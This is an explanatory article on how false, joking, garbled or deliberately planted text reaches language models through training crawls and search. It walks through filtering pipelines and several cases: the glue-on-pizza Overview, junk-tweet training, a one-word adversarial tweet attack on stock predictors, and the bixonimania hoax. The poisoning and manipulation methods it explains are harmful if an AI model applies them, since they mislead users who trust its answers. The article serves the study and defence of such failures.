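# Poisoned and unreliable sources: what reading systems take in from social media, websites, textbooks and machine-made transcripts

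## How text from the web, books and recordings reaches a reading system

A reading system is a program that answers questions about text, summarises it or extracts facts from it. Today it is usually a language model, which has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next and writes its answers by making such predictions one after another. Text reaches it by two routes. Training input is the text from which the model learns its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Reading-time input is text that a user gives to the finished model, or that a search finds for it, while it works on a request. Nobody has vouched for much of the text on either route, which comes from web pages, forum posts, books, and transcripts that speech recognition software made from recordings.

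### Reading comprehension and its test sets

These systems come out of research on machine reading comprehension, in which a system receives a passage and a question and has to return an answer that the passage supports. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the task with a Wikipedia paragraph on precipitation and the question of what causes it to fall. The system has to find the phrase "falls under gravity", treat "under" as pointing to a cause and not a place, and return "gravity". Paid online workers wrote the dataset's 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles, and every answer is a stretch of words from the passage.

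An answer on such a test counts as correct if it agrees with the passage. If the paragraph had attributed rainfall to magnetism, "magnetism" would have been marked correct. This convention did little harm when the passages came from Wikipedia's 10,000 most prominent articles, but later test sets kept it while taking their passages from other sources.

*TWEETQA* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2019) moved the task to social media, with 13,757 questions about tweets. It used only tweets that CNN and NBC had embedded in news articles, so journalists had made the first selection. Tweets still brought a new difficulty, as 17.3% of a sample of 150 questions required the reader to work out how the text related to its author. In one tweet the singer Jay Sean mourns the actor Paul Walker, and the question asks why "Sean" is upset, but only the account name under the tweet shows that Sean wrote it.

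*Are You Smarter Than A Sixth Grader?* (Kembhavi, Seo and colleagues, 2017) brought school textbooks into the field with a test set known as TQA. The Allen Institute for AI built TQA largely from the free science curriculum of CK-12, an educational publisher. *Beyond Retrieval* (2025) gives its size as 1,076 lessons and 26,260 questions. One sample lesson compares a cell to a plastic bag full of Jell-O, an analogy that helps a twelve-year-old but is literally false.

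In *Spoken SQuAD*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2018) used a synthetic voice to read the Wikipedia articles aloud and a speech recogniser to transcribe them. The word error rate (substituted, deleted and inserted words, divided by the number of words spoken) was about 23%. In one passage, "San Bernardino area" became "San Bernardino harry", and a model chose "harry" as the answer to a question beginning with "who". Even after the team discarded every question whose answer no longer appeared in the transcript, the average score of five reading models fell by about a quarter.

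The programs in these early experiments were specialists, built for one kind of test. General language models have since replaced them. The *Survey of Natural Language Processing for Education* (2024) lists a top score on TQA of 84.2, achieved by Llama-2, a general model from Meta. The researchers combined it with retrieval, in which software searches for relevant text and gives it to the model. The best specialist listed scored 74.4.

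### Mistakes and plants

A long comment on a public forum might include the sentence "Hail falls only in winter." This is false, because hail comes from thunderstorms and in much of the world is most common in the warmer months. The comment is an example of user-generated content, which is text that members of the public can add to a site, such as comments, forum posts and wiki edits.

The commenter may have confused hail with snow, in which case the text is unreliable, meaning that it is wrong but nobody intended the error. Or the commenter may want chatbots to repeat the claim, which would be manipulation. That motive is more plausible when the claim is about a product or a politician. Data poisoning is the deliberate placing of text where a model will learn from it or read it, in order to change what the model does. The aim may be a false answer to everyone who asks, or a backdoor, which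 is a behaviour trained into the model that appears only when a particular phrase is present. Jokes fit neither category well. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) mentions the meme "Tim doesn't cook anymore", about the head of Apple. Whoever wrote it chose the words deliberately but did not want to mislead anybody.

Language models take in text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The same false comment about the weather becomes the same tokens in the same order whether its writer was mistaken or lying. But a manipulator can post the comment two hundred times, choose sites that crawlers visit often, and reword it until it passes a filter, whereas nobody adapts an honest mistake to get it through. A filter that copes well with ordinary junk may therefore still fail against a determined manipulator. Checking the claim against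 a good weather reference would catch the error in either case.

### The training route

Training begins with a crawl, in which a program downloads web pages in bulk. The largest public crawl is Common Crawl, run by a nonprofit of the same name. Barolo (2026) notes in *From Tokens to Agents* that commercial developers keep the detailed composition of their training data private. Open projects therefore give the clearest view of the later stages. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented their project from the first download to the finished model. They started with 252.6 billion crawled documents, with a cutoff at the end of 2024.

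At this point the hail sentence still has the context a careful reader would want. The crawl record holds the web address, the download date and the whole page, including the username, the thread title and perhaps a reply that points out the mistake. These details are the beginnings of provenance, the record of where a text came from, who made it, when, and what has been done to it since.

Next, software extracts the main text from each page. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish model, used text extracted from the raw pages because the plain-text version that Common Crawl supplies still contains menus and boilerplate. This leftover text is useless for learning Turkish, but it is where a site tends to print its name or a notice that its articles are satire, so extraction can remove those as well. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, extracted each page's publication date and note that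 existing pipelines do not keep it.

The Olmo 3 team then removed pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, spam, and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. The blocklist works because each page still has its web address attached at this stage. A comment about hail, written in ordinary English on an ordinary forum, would pass these filters.

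Removing duplicates brought the collection down to 9.7 billion documents. The team removed exact copies first, then near-copies, keeping the version with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-copies. If other sites had copied the page with the hail comment, the surviving version could be one of those copies, with the copying site's address as its source label.

The remaining documents go through a quality filter, a rule or classifier that decides which crawled documents to keep. Olmo 3's classifier was trained on chatbot conversations and forum explanations as good examples and a sample of general web text as bad ones. It therefore scores documents by how closely they resemble a helpful explanation, and hardly at all by whether they are true. A fluent, confident paragraph that wrongly explains why hail needs winter air could score fairly well. The score matters a good deal because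 the team repeated documents from the highest quality bands up to seven times in the training mix. Gan and colleagues compared four widely used pipelines and judged that FineWeb and Nemotron-CC partly capture factual accuracy, while DCLM and C4 do not address it. Olmo 3's filtering closely follows DCLM.

Forum text can also lose its context when comments are separated from their threads. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier open collection of the same name. They tested whether to keep Reddit threads together or treat each comment as a separate document, and chose separate comments because models trained on them scored better. They also dropped comments that had under 500 characters or fewer than three votes. These rules would have removed the hail sentence if it was posted on its own, but kept a popular long comment containing it, without the reply that corrected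 it. On web pages, removing repeated paragraphs also removed, among other things, the byline that appears under all articles by the same author.

The remaining text goes into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across the whole collection. Olmo 3's mix came to 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% came from Common Crawl, 13.6% from academic PDFs, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister textbook project, Wikibooks. The files often still hold a web address beside each document, but ordinary pretraining does not use it. The model gets only the text and, as Gao and colleagues put it, treats all content "as equivalent samples", whether it is a meme or a biography. The hail sentence loses the last of its source label at this stage.

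Training can include the name of the site each document came from. Gao and colleagues put it in front of every document for the first 90% of training and left it off for the rest, so that the model would also work without it. A model of 1.6 billion parameters then matched ordinary training with a third less data. When they put the name of a trivia site in front of test questions, the model scored 7.3 percentage points higher on one test of common knowledge than with the name of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. Evidently a site's name carries information that ordinary training discards. This doesn't show that the model had learned which sites to trust, because scrambled addresses also worked. Gao and colleagues suggest that the label mainly groups documents by source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) confirms the gain from addresses but reports none from quality scores or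 topic labels, although Gao and colleagues had got topic labels to work as well.

After pretraining, the Olmo 3 team trained on a further 100 billion tokens of selected and machine-written text. A language model rewrote posts and comments from academically relevant parts of Reddit as multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9% of this mix. Another model turned Wikipedia passages into reading-comprehension exercises modelled on older test sets like SQuAD. Rewriting like this could turn the hail comment into a quiz question with "winter" as the correct answer. The question would look like part of an exam and would no longer show who made the claim.

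Post-training is the later training that makes the model follow instructions and behave as intended. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, write that models are usually trained first on a very large generic dataset, then on more specific ones for tasks such as question answering. This later stage is unlikely to correct old errors. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites evidence that post-training leaves the places where a model stores its knowledge largely unchanged.

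### The reading-time route

A finished model has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which the collection of its training data stopped. Barolo gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with a cutoff of September 2024. Any later text, and any private document regardless of date, has to be supplied with the request.

A user may paste or upload the text. Otherwise the software turns the request into a search query, receives a ranked list of pages, cuts them into passages and picks the ones that match best. It puts these passages and the question into the model's context, the text available to the model while it writes. Olmo 3's context holds about 65,000 tokens, enough for a short book. The model then answers using the context and the information already stored in its parameters.

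When a system finds the hail comment through search, the comment can keep its source label much longer. The search result includes an address and a title, and often a date. Some information is first lost when the software splits the page into passages, because a passage from the middle of a thread omits the username and the correcting reply. The software's developer decides whether the address enters the model's context with the passage. The model may then write that a forum user claims hail falls only in winter, with a link, or it may state the claim as fact. If the user pasted or dictated the sentence, its only label is whatever the user chose to add.

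Rajpurkar and colleagues point out that systems which search a large collection can make use of an answer appearing in several documents, while a system with one passage has nothing to compare. Comparing documents helps guard against a lone mistake, but it may make a system more likely to accept a false sentence that other sites have copied or that somebody posted two hundred times.

### Taking the sentence out again

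If a user notices the false answer and it came from the search, the operator can block the page so that the next search does not return it. The operator also has to block copies elsewhere and remove any notes the system saved from the page. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists information that can still be recovered from an agent's memory among the problems of removal. If someone has posted the wrong answer on a website, the next crawl may also collect it for training.

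If the error came from training, it can't be fixed by blocking a page. Each passage of training text slightly changes a great many parameters, and the model uses those same parameters for everything else it does. The cause is also hard to find. Soldaini and colleagues, who assembled and published Dolma, say it is impossible to inspect the whole collection, and outsiders have no access to the collections behind commercial models. The error also goes unnoticed until somebody asks about hail.

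Deleting the document and training the model again would work, but no developer will pay to do that over one sentence about the weather. Training the larger Olmo 3 model, which is modest in size by commercial standards, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million.

An alternative that takes less computing is unlearning, which means trying to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods sacrifice some practicality, completeness or robustness. Often the knowledge is only hidden. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* reports that a little targeted retraining can often bring it back, and *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* warns that suppressing an answer more strongly does not necessarily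 remove it better. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing one link in a chain of facts often leaves the rest in place, and that removal in one language does not necessarily carry over to others, so a model that has stopped giving the wrong answer about hail in English may still give it in Turkish.

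## Social media posts: jokes, junk and false alarms

Readers of a post on Reddit, Facebook or X (formerly Twitter) rely on a lot of context outside its text. They may know the account, have read the post it answers, or remember that people on that forum mostly joke. Without this context, a sarcastic sentence can look just like a sincere one. Some posts, like the Jay Sean tweet in TWEETQA, make full sense only to someone who knows who wrote them. Many forum authors use invented usernames, so nobody can check whether someone giving advice about a rash is a doctor.

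Copying makes this worse, because each copy of a claim seems to come from another person who believes it. Automated accounts can produce copies in bulk. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which is mainly about comments planted in crawled pages, cites evidence from Shao and colleagues (2018) that coordinated networks of these accounts amplify low-credibility posts.

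Votes and shares measure a post's attention rather than its quality. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, point out that a badly written post can become popular because an influential account posted it. Of the tweets they collected, 43% had no engagement, so this signal was missing for them. Software that rates tone gave the short, popular tweets about three times the negative-sentiment score of long, little-noticed ones, though length may explain part of the difference.

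### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, answers that a language model writes from search results, to everyone in the United States. Somebody searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza". According to Futurism's *In Deep Dish*, the Overview first suggested mixing cheese into the sauce, then suggested adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue".

The apparent source was an 11-year-old Reddit comment by a user called "fucksmith". The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* quotes the commenter as preferring Elmer's school glue and promising that it would "add a little unique flavor". The comment was a joke rather than an attempt to mislead AI Overviews, which did not exist when it was posted. In February 2024, after Google had agreed to pay for Reddit's content, Reddit users did discuss feeding false posts to AI.

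The thread's title, "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily", nearly matches the search query. A joke sits under the same title as the serious replies, so a search for relevant pages will find it just as easily. Futurism noted that the comment had only eight upvotes, so popularity does not explain the choice.

A person who opens the thread can tell from the username and the remark about flavour that the comment is a joke, and already knows that glue is not food. The Overview gave its readers the advice without the username or the remark. Google did not disclose whether the model had received the username along with the comment.

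Google explained the errors in a blog post, *AI Overviews*. It wrote that mistakes usually come from misreading a query or a page, or from a shortage of good pages, and that Overviews show only information that top web results back up. The glue answer met that standard, because a page in the results did recommend glue. SQuAD's scoring has the same weakness, because it compares answers with reference answers taken from a passage, whether or not the passage is true.

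Another Overview recommended eating rocks. Google called the question of how many rocks to eat a data void, meaning that few reliable pages discuss it. A satirical article had covered the question, and a geological software company had republished it on its own website. The copy therefore had a web address that looked relevant and respectable instead of one that named a humour site.

The system also misread news coverage of the mistake. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) reports that when the Verge, a technology site, later asked Google how much glue to put on pizza, Google gave the same advice, this time citing a Business Insider article about the mistake. Fortune's own reporters then tried similar searches and got no Overview, so Google may have blocked the subject by then.

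Google also limited satire in Overviews, reduced the use of user-generated content where the advice could mislead, and stopped showing Overviews for some nonsensical queries. It still used forums, which it described as often a great source of first-hand information.

Posts still make up a large part of what these systems read. In an analysis for the New York Times, the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on a standard set of factual questions. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Facebook and Reddit were the second- and fourth-most-cited of 5,380 sources, according to the Times report carried by the Miami Herald. Overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time when they were right and 7% when they were wrong. That difference is small, and obscure questions could explain it by leading both to Facebook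 pages and to wrong answers. Posts also do not explain every error, since Oumi found that about half of the Overviews contained facts that the cited pages did not support.

Products vary widely in how much user-generated content they take in. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* describes a Cornell Tech study of research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report with citations. In the open-source agents, 16.7% to 23.4% of retrieved web addresses led to user-generated sources, most often Reddit. Such sources made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent.

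### Training on junk posts

When a Google AI Overview misreads a joke, it gives one bad answer, which Google can remove. Xing and colleagues asked whether training a model on poor posts does more general damage. They borrowed the term "brain rot", Oxford's word of the year for 2024, for the supposed effect of trivial online content on people.

The researchers took four finished models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and trained them further on tweets. They defined junk in two ways, by engagement and by quality. Under the engagement definition, junk tweets were short (under 30 tokens) and popular (an engagement count above 500), while control tweets were long (over 100 tokens) and not viral. For the quality definition, a GPT model classed conspiracy theories, clickbait, unsupported claims, spam and showing off as junk, and well-sourced or thoughtful tweets as controls. Each set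 held 1.22 million tokens, and each model trained on its set three times. The researchers then gave all the models, including an untouched one for comparison, the same short instruction training.

The team tested reasoning with ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and asked the models to write out their steps. They tested how well the models handled long texts with RULER, which requires a model to find or combine details scattered through about 4,000 tokens. A revised version of the paper, from October 2026, adds comparisons with random tweets and with C4, a collection of ordinary web pages. The scores below are for Meta's Llama 3 8B under the engagement definition.

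| Text used for further training | Science questions (%) | Long texts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long tweets that were not viral | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 |

The model lost 20 points on the science questions after junk training and more than 10 after training on ordinary web pages, so about half of the loss also occurs without junk. On long texts, random tweets did much more harm than web pages, which did little. Half of the tweets in the collection had 30 tokens or fewer, and training on such short texts may well make a model worse at long ones. On the SQuAD questions in RULER, the score fell from 77.9 to 57.1 after junk training and to 72.5 after training on the control tweets.

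Shortness explains only part of the damage. When Xing and colleagues selected tweets by popularity alone, the science score was 16.6 points lower with popular tweets than with ignored ones, compared with a 10-point difference when they selected by length alone. The model never receives the vote counts, so popular tweets must differ in their wording. The team found more anger, insults and use of "I" in the junk set, but did not establish that any of these caused the damage. Repetition was not the cause, because the junk set contained fewer duplicates than the control.

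The model's most common failure was answering without reasoning first. This accounted for 75% of its wrong answers on the science questions after full junk training, and 30% after training on tweets selected only for being short. This suggests that the model had, to some extent, learned to reply briefly. Six rounds of criticism from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, brought the rate of skipped reasoning back to about its original level, though the criticism also supplied some of the stronger model's reasoning. When Llama criticised its own answers, it made more errors than before.

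Junk defined by quality did less harm than junk defined by engagement. The science score was 67.7, compared with 76.6 for its control, and the long-text score was 86.2, compared with 93.8. Most of the loss disappeared once a fifth of the training text came from the control set, but junk defined by engagement still caused a large loss at the same mixture. A developer who removes only tweets that look false or sensational would therefore miss the more damaging junk. Dolma's length rule for Reddit comments would exclude very short posts, but its vote rule favours popular ones, and the glue comment had enough votes to pass.

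Llama 3 8B's scores fell the most among the four models. Qwen 3 4B, a newer model from Alibaba, scored 3.9 points lower on the science questions after training on engagement junk than after training on the control data, and 0.8 points lower on long texts. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters lost 5 points on the science questions when it answered without written reasoning, but the team compared it only with its original version, so some of the loss may come from further training of any kind.

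Retraining repaired part of the damage. Xing and colleagues increased the instruction training from 5,000 examples to 50,000, or 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. This reduced the gap to the original model from 23 points to 9 on long texts, but only from 20 points to 17.3 on the science questions. Further training on up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web text helped less. These amounts are small for commercial training, so a developer with more data and computing power might do better.

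The experiment trained a finished model further on a concentrated set of tweets, and the damage depended on the size of the training steps. With steps a tenth of the usual size, the junk-trained model scored 87.6 on long texts, against 91.9 for the control. With steps ten times the usual size, the junk-trained model scored 11.6 and the control 40.3, so even the good tweets did severe damage. In ordinary pretraining, posts are mixed with trillions of tokens of other text, and the experiment can't show how much harm they do there. It also doesn't test whether a model comes to believe false claims in the tweets, since the scores measure skills. Xing and colleagues warn against extending the results to Reddit or other platforms, and say they cannot separate the effect of misinformation from that of other junk. No outside group appears to have published a replication.

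### False alarms in the stock market

Traders were using software to read posts long before search engines used language models to summarise them. On April 23, 2013, a hacker posted a false report from the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency: "Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is Injured". *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that this erased $136 billion of stock market value in 60 seconds. Prices recovered within minutes, once it was clear that the report was false. Human traders also read the tweet, so software may not have caused the whole fall.

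Checking the author would not have helped, because the account belonged to a respected news agency and the tweet looked like a news flash. A system that trusted the Associated Press more than an anonymous forum user would have been more likely to accept it. Waiting for a second news agency to confirm the explosions would have exposed the hoax, but a trader who waits may lose money if the news is true.

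Hacked accounts are rare. Xie and colleagues studied what an attacker could do with an ordinary account. They tested three models that use past prices and recent tweets to predict whether a share price will rise or fall the next day. The data covered 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. The attacker could not change anyone else's tweet, but could add a quote tweet, which repeats an existing tweet under a new account. The added copy differed from the original by one word.

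In one example, the mining company BHP had announced a demerger with details "expected to be filled in on Tuesday". The copy replaced "filled" with "exercised", and the prediction changed from up to down. The new sentence contains no bad news about BHP, and a person would probably take the slightly odd wording for a typing error.

One such tweet reversed 16% to 17% of each model's correct predictions when the team used its main method. Randomly chosen changes reversed 4.5% and 5.1% in two of the models and 11.9% in the third, so the third model was unstable even when the changes weren't designed to fool it. The best models of this kind were right only about 60% of the time. If a sixth of their correct predictions became wrong and the rest of their predictions stayed the same, their accuracy would fall to about 50%, the level of chance.

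The team also simulated an investor who started with $10,000 and followed one model's predictions for about two years. The investor ended up with $3,200 less when the model read the altered tweets than when it did not. The simulation used historical prices, so it measures the harm to someone who trusts the model, not an effect on the market like that of the 2013 hoax. The attack also relied on access to the model's internal calculations, which outsiders do not normally have.

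In later work on a different kind of system, research agents, the Cornell Tech team also added text to genuine discussions instead of changing what others had written. Help Net Security reports that this altered the agents' answers and required no access to the model.

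## Textbooks, papers and other text that looks authoritative

A developer who wants to avoid junk posts can look for text that reads like a textbook. A good textbook defines its terms, takes one idea at a time and works through examples, and an editor has usually checked it. Many web pages use the same style but haven't been checked, and a program that selects text by its style will take both.

### Why developers want text like textbooks

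The idea caught on in 2023 with *Textbooks Are All You Need*, in which Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft described phi-1, a small model that writes code. They had GPT-4 rate the educational value of a sample of code files, trained a simple classifier on the ratings, and kept the files it scored highly. They also had GPT-3.5 write textbook passages and exercises. With only 1.3 billion parameters, phi-1 solved about half of a standard set of programming problems, more than many much larger models of the time. That score is no longer impressive, but the method has spread.

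*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used a classifier to select educational text from the open web. FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, and FineWeb-Edu is the part that the classifier judged educational. Meta and Microsoft had already used this technique on private data for Llama 3 and Phi-3.

To build the classifier, the team first had Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters score about 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5. They told it to award points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear writing and resemblance to a textbook chapter. Correctness was not one of the criteria. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these scores, since running Llama on the whole collection would have cost far too much. They ran the small model on all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 processor hours, and dropped every page that scored below 3. That removed about 92% of the text. A threshold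 of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another dataset built from FineWeb.

Two lessons on hail might both define it as balls of ice, explain in order how the ice grows, and finish with questions for the class. One correctly says that hail grows in the rising air of a thunderstorm, while the other says that it needs winter air. Llama may score the second lesson lower for this mistake. But the small classifier learns patterns that predict the score across pages on every subject. Definitions, school vocabulary and orderly explanations appear on thousands of those pages, while false statements about hail appear on a handful at most, too few to learn from. The classifier will probably give the two lessons nearly the same score and rank both above a blunt but correct forum reply.

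The filter brings in useful knowledge. A test model trained on FineWeb-Edu beat models trained on other open web datasets on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and on two sets of school science questions. The selected pages must therefore contain plenty of correct facts, and pages that look like lessons are probably right more often than the average page. But exams cover what most textbooks agree on, so a model could score well and still have learned many errors about obscure subjects.

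Later developers have combined educational text with other kinds. *SmolLM2* (2025) found that FineWeb-Edu gave better results on exam-style tests, while DCLM, which has more conversational pages, gave better results on tests of common sense. It settled on a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. *EngGPT2* (2026) combined FineWeb-Edu with FineMath, a mathematics collection whose classifier scores clear reasoning and the quality of step-by-step solutions. That comes closer to judging correctness, because a wrong step makes a solution worse, but the classifier predicts a score without checking the steps.

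Complete nonsense can get through the more basic filters that produce FineWeb. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched 443 million FineWeb documents for pages made by Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in a maze of machine-made text, and found one. It contained phrases like "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". FineWeb's language filter had rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence, which was reasonable because the words are English. A single page will not harm a model, and the educational classifier might have rejected this one, but the finding supports the paper's recommendation that developers check the correctness or provenance of text as well as its surface features.

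### How authoritative text goes wrong

A textbook can be out of date. One printed in 2005 lists Pluto as the ninth planet, which was correct until astronomers reclassified it in 2006. The year of the edition is on the title page, so a reading system given only a passage from chapter four does not see it.

Other statements are deliberate simplifications. A primary school book may teach that nobody can take five from three, which works until the class reaches negative numbers. FineWeb-Edu's scoring instructions favoured grade-school text, so its filter is especially likely to select such simplifications. A model also trains on more advanced books that contradict them, but ordinary training doesn't mark which statements were meant for children.

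Textbook authors also copy from one another. For decades, schoolbooks printed a map of the tongue with sweetness at the tip and bitterness at the back, although every part of the tongue that has taste buds can detect all the basic tastes. The map came from a misreading of a German paper from 1901. A system that compares ten of these books will find that they agree, but only because they repeat the same mistake.

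Governments sometimes decide what a history book may contain. The Soviet secret police carried out the Katyn massacre of Polish officers, but until 1990 the official Soviet account blamed German forces. Books that followed this account had real authors, editors and publishers, so checking who produced them would not have exposed the error.

Machine-written books can look like textbooks even though no expert wrote them. In 2023 the New York Mycological Society warned foragers about AI-written mushroom guides on Amazon, in which a mistake could kill a reader. Developers also use models to write lessons for training other models, as Microsoft did for phi-1, and any mistake in the lessons passes to the model trained on them.

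Old books and papers also bring scanning errors, because the software that turns photographed pages into text can misread letters. This process is called optical character recognition, or OCR. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, gives a measure of the damage. Its developers searched for visibly damaged words, such as ones with a digit or a capital letter in the middle. They flagged 1.83% of the 3.1 billion words in the scans and 0.26% of the words in clean transcriptions, where most flags were false alarms. The difference, 1.57 percentage points, comes to almost 49 million damaged words. The true number is probably higher, because this method misses errors that produce another ordinary word.

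*Common Corpus* (2025) offers a model that detects scanning errors, trained on about 1,000 documents in which people had marked them. The model evaluates each token in context, which is more precise than giving the whole document a single score but too slow to use easily on very large collections.

### Vegetative electron microscopy

Software can also recognise every letter correctly and still produce nonsense. In 1959 the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed a two-column article with "vegetative" in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Vegetative bacteria are growing cells rather than dormant spores, and electron microscopy makes images with a beam of electrons. A program that reads straight across the page joins them into "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist.

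The phrase has since appeared in new research. Retraction Watch (2025), a site that follows problems in scientific publishing, reports that a Russian chemist noticed it in 2022 in a paper about breaking down ibuprofen in waste water. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, found it in more papers, mostly by authors in Iran. He suggested that a language model had learned the phrase from the misread article and written it into text that other authors then copied.

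Readers of the site proposed a simpler explanation. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by one dot, so a translator could have turned "scanning electron microscopy", a common technique, into "vegetative electron microscopy". Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, think both the bad scan and the mistranslation played a part. They found the phrase in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. The phrase in those papers cannot have come from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and a mistranslation explains it better than a bad scan does.

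Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original 1950s papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In GPT-3.5, a later version, the nonsense phrase was 2.2 times as likely as the best alternative. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still made the error.

The researchers concluded that the models had most likely picked up the phrase from Common Crawl. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* points out that they could reach this conclusion only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3. The evidence for this route is only suggestive. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, so it could remember rarer phrases, and OpenAI had also trained it on two collections of books. The phrase became more common in the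 2020s, when authors began using such models, but no one has proved that a model wrote it into any particular paper.

By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers on Google Scholar. Springer Nature had retracted the ibuprofen paper, partly over concerns about its peer review. Another publisher, Elsevier, at first defended the wording in a 2024 paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", even though the material was cellulose made by bacteria. It later issued a correction. A developer could delete every document that contains the phrase, but that would also remove the articles explaining the mistake, and it would not catch nonsense phrases that nobody has noticed yet.

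### Bixonimania

The microscopy error was an accident, but Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, planted a false disease on purpose to show students how a claim gets from the web into a chatbot's answers. She and her colleagues invented bixonimania, a condition of sore eyes and discoloured eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Thunström explains that she had Common Crawl in mind and invented a researcher and a university because she expected systems to rank such sources highly.

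The first blog post appeared on Medium, a publishing site, in mid-March 2024. On April 26 and May 6, the team put two papers on a preprint server, which hosts studies before peer review. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". Neither his university nor its city exists. In the methods section, the team wrote "This entire paper is made up" and described 50 made-up participants. They thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and listed funding from the Galactic Triad and the Sideshow Bob Foundation.

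In April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers came from questions that used the invented name and so implied that the disease exists, while others came from questions about blue light and eyelid colour. When Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

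Some scientists also believed bixonimania was real. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in India. They found more severe darkening in patients who spent more time at screens, and described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, citing the second preprint. The article appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, in November 2024, which gave the false disease a journal reference alongside real data that seemed to fit it. Thunström believes this made chatbots more confident, but has not reported a before-and-after comparison.

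*Cureus* retracted the article on March 30, 2026, after a *Nature* reporter asked about it. *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* (Tangermann) quotes the retraction notice, which cites "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". The server withdrew the second preprint, *Bixonimania* by "Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep" (2024), on April 10, almost two years after posting it.

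### Learned in training or found by search

The dates suggest that at least the early answers came from web search, although Thunström presents the experiment as a demonstration of how training data shapes a model. KevinMD (2026), a medical commentary site, dates Copilot's reply to April 13, 2024. That was four weeks after the first blog post and 13 days before the first preprint, so the warning signs in the preprints could not have affected the reply. Developers usually stop collecting training data months before they release a model, whereas Copilot could search the web while answering. Bixonimania was also a data void, because nobody but its inventors had written about it.

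Answers from 2025 and 2026 could have come through either training or search. Developers could by then have trained new models on the blog posts, the preprints and the *Cureus* article, and a search could still find all of them. One way to tell which would be to ask the same model with search on and off, and to compare it with a model whose training data ended before March 2024. Neither Scientific American nor Smithsonian magazine mentions such a test, and Thunström notes that chatbots also take in information from the live internet. Researchers who plant medical falsehoods directly in a model's training data avoid this problem because they control what it learned.

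In a reply to *Nature* in March 2026, ChatGPT called bixonimania "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it described the disease as real. The change could have come from different search results or from chance, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. OpenAI told *Nature* that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. After *Nature* published its report on April 7, several chatbots began to give correct answers. By then a search for the word could find news coverage of the hoax, so a chatbot could answer correctly without recognising a fake paper.

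## How speech recognition puts wrong words into transcripts

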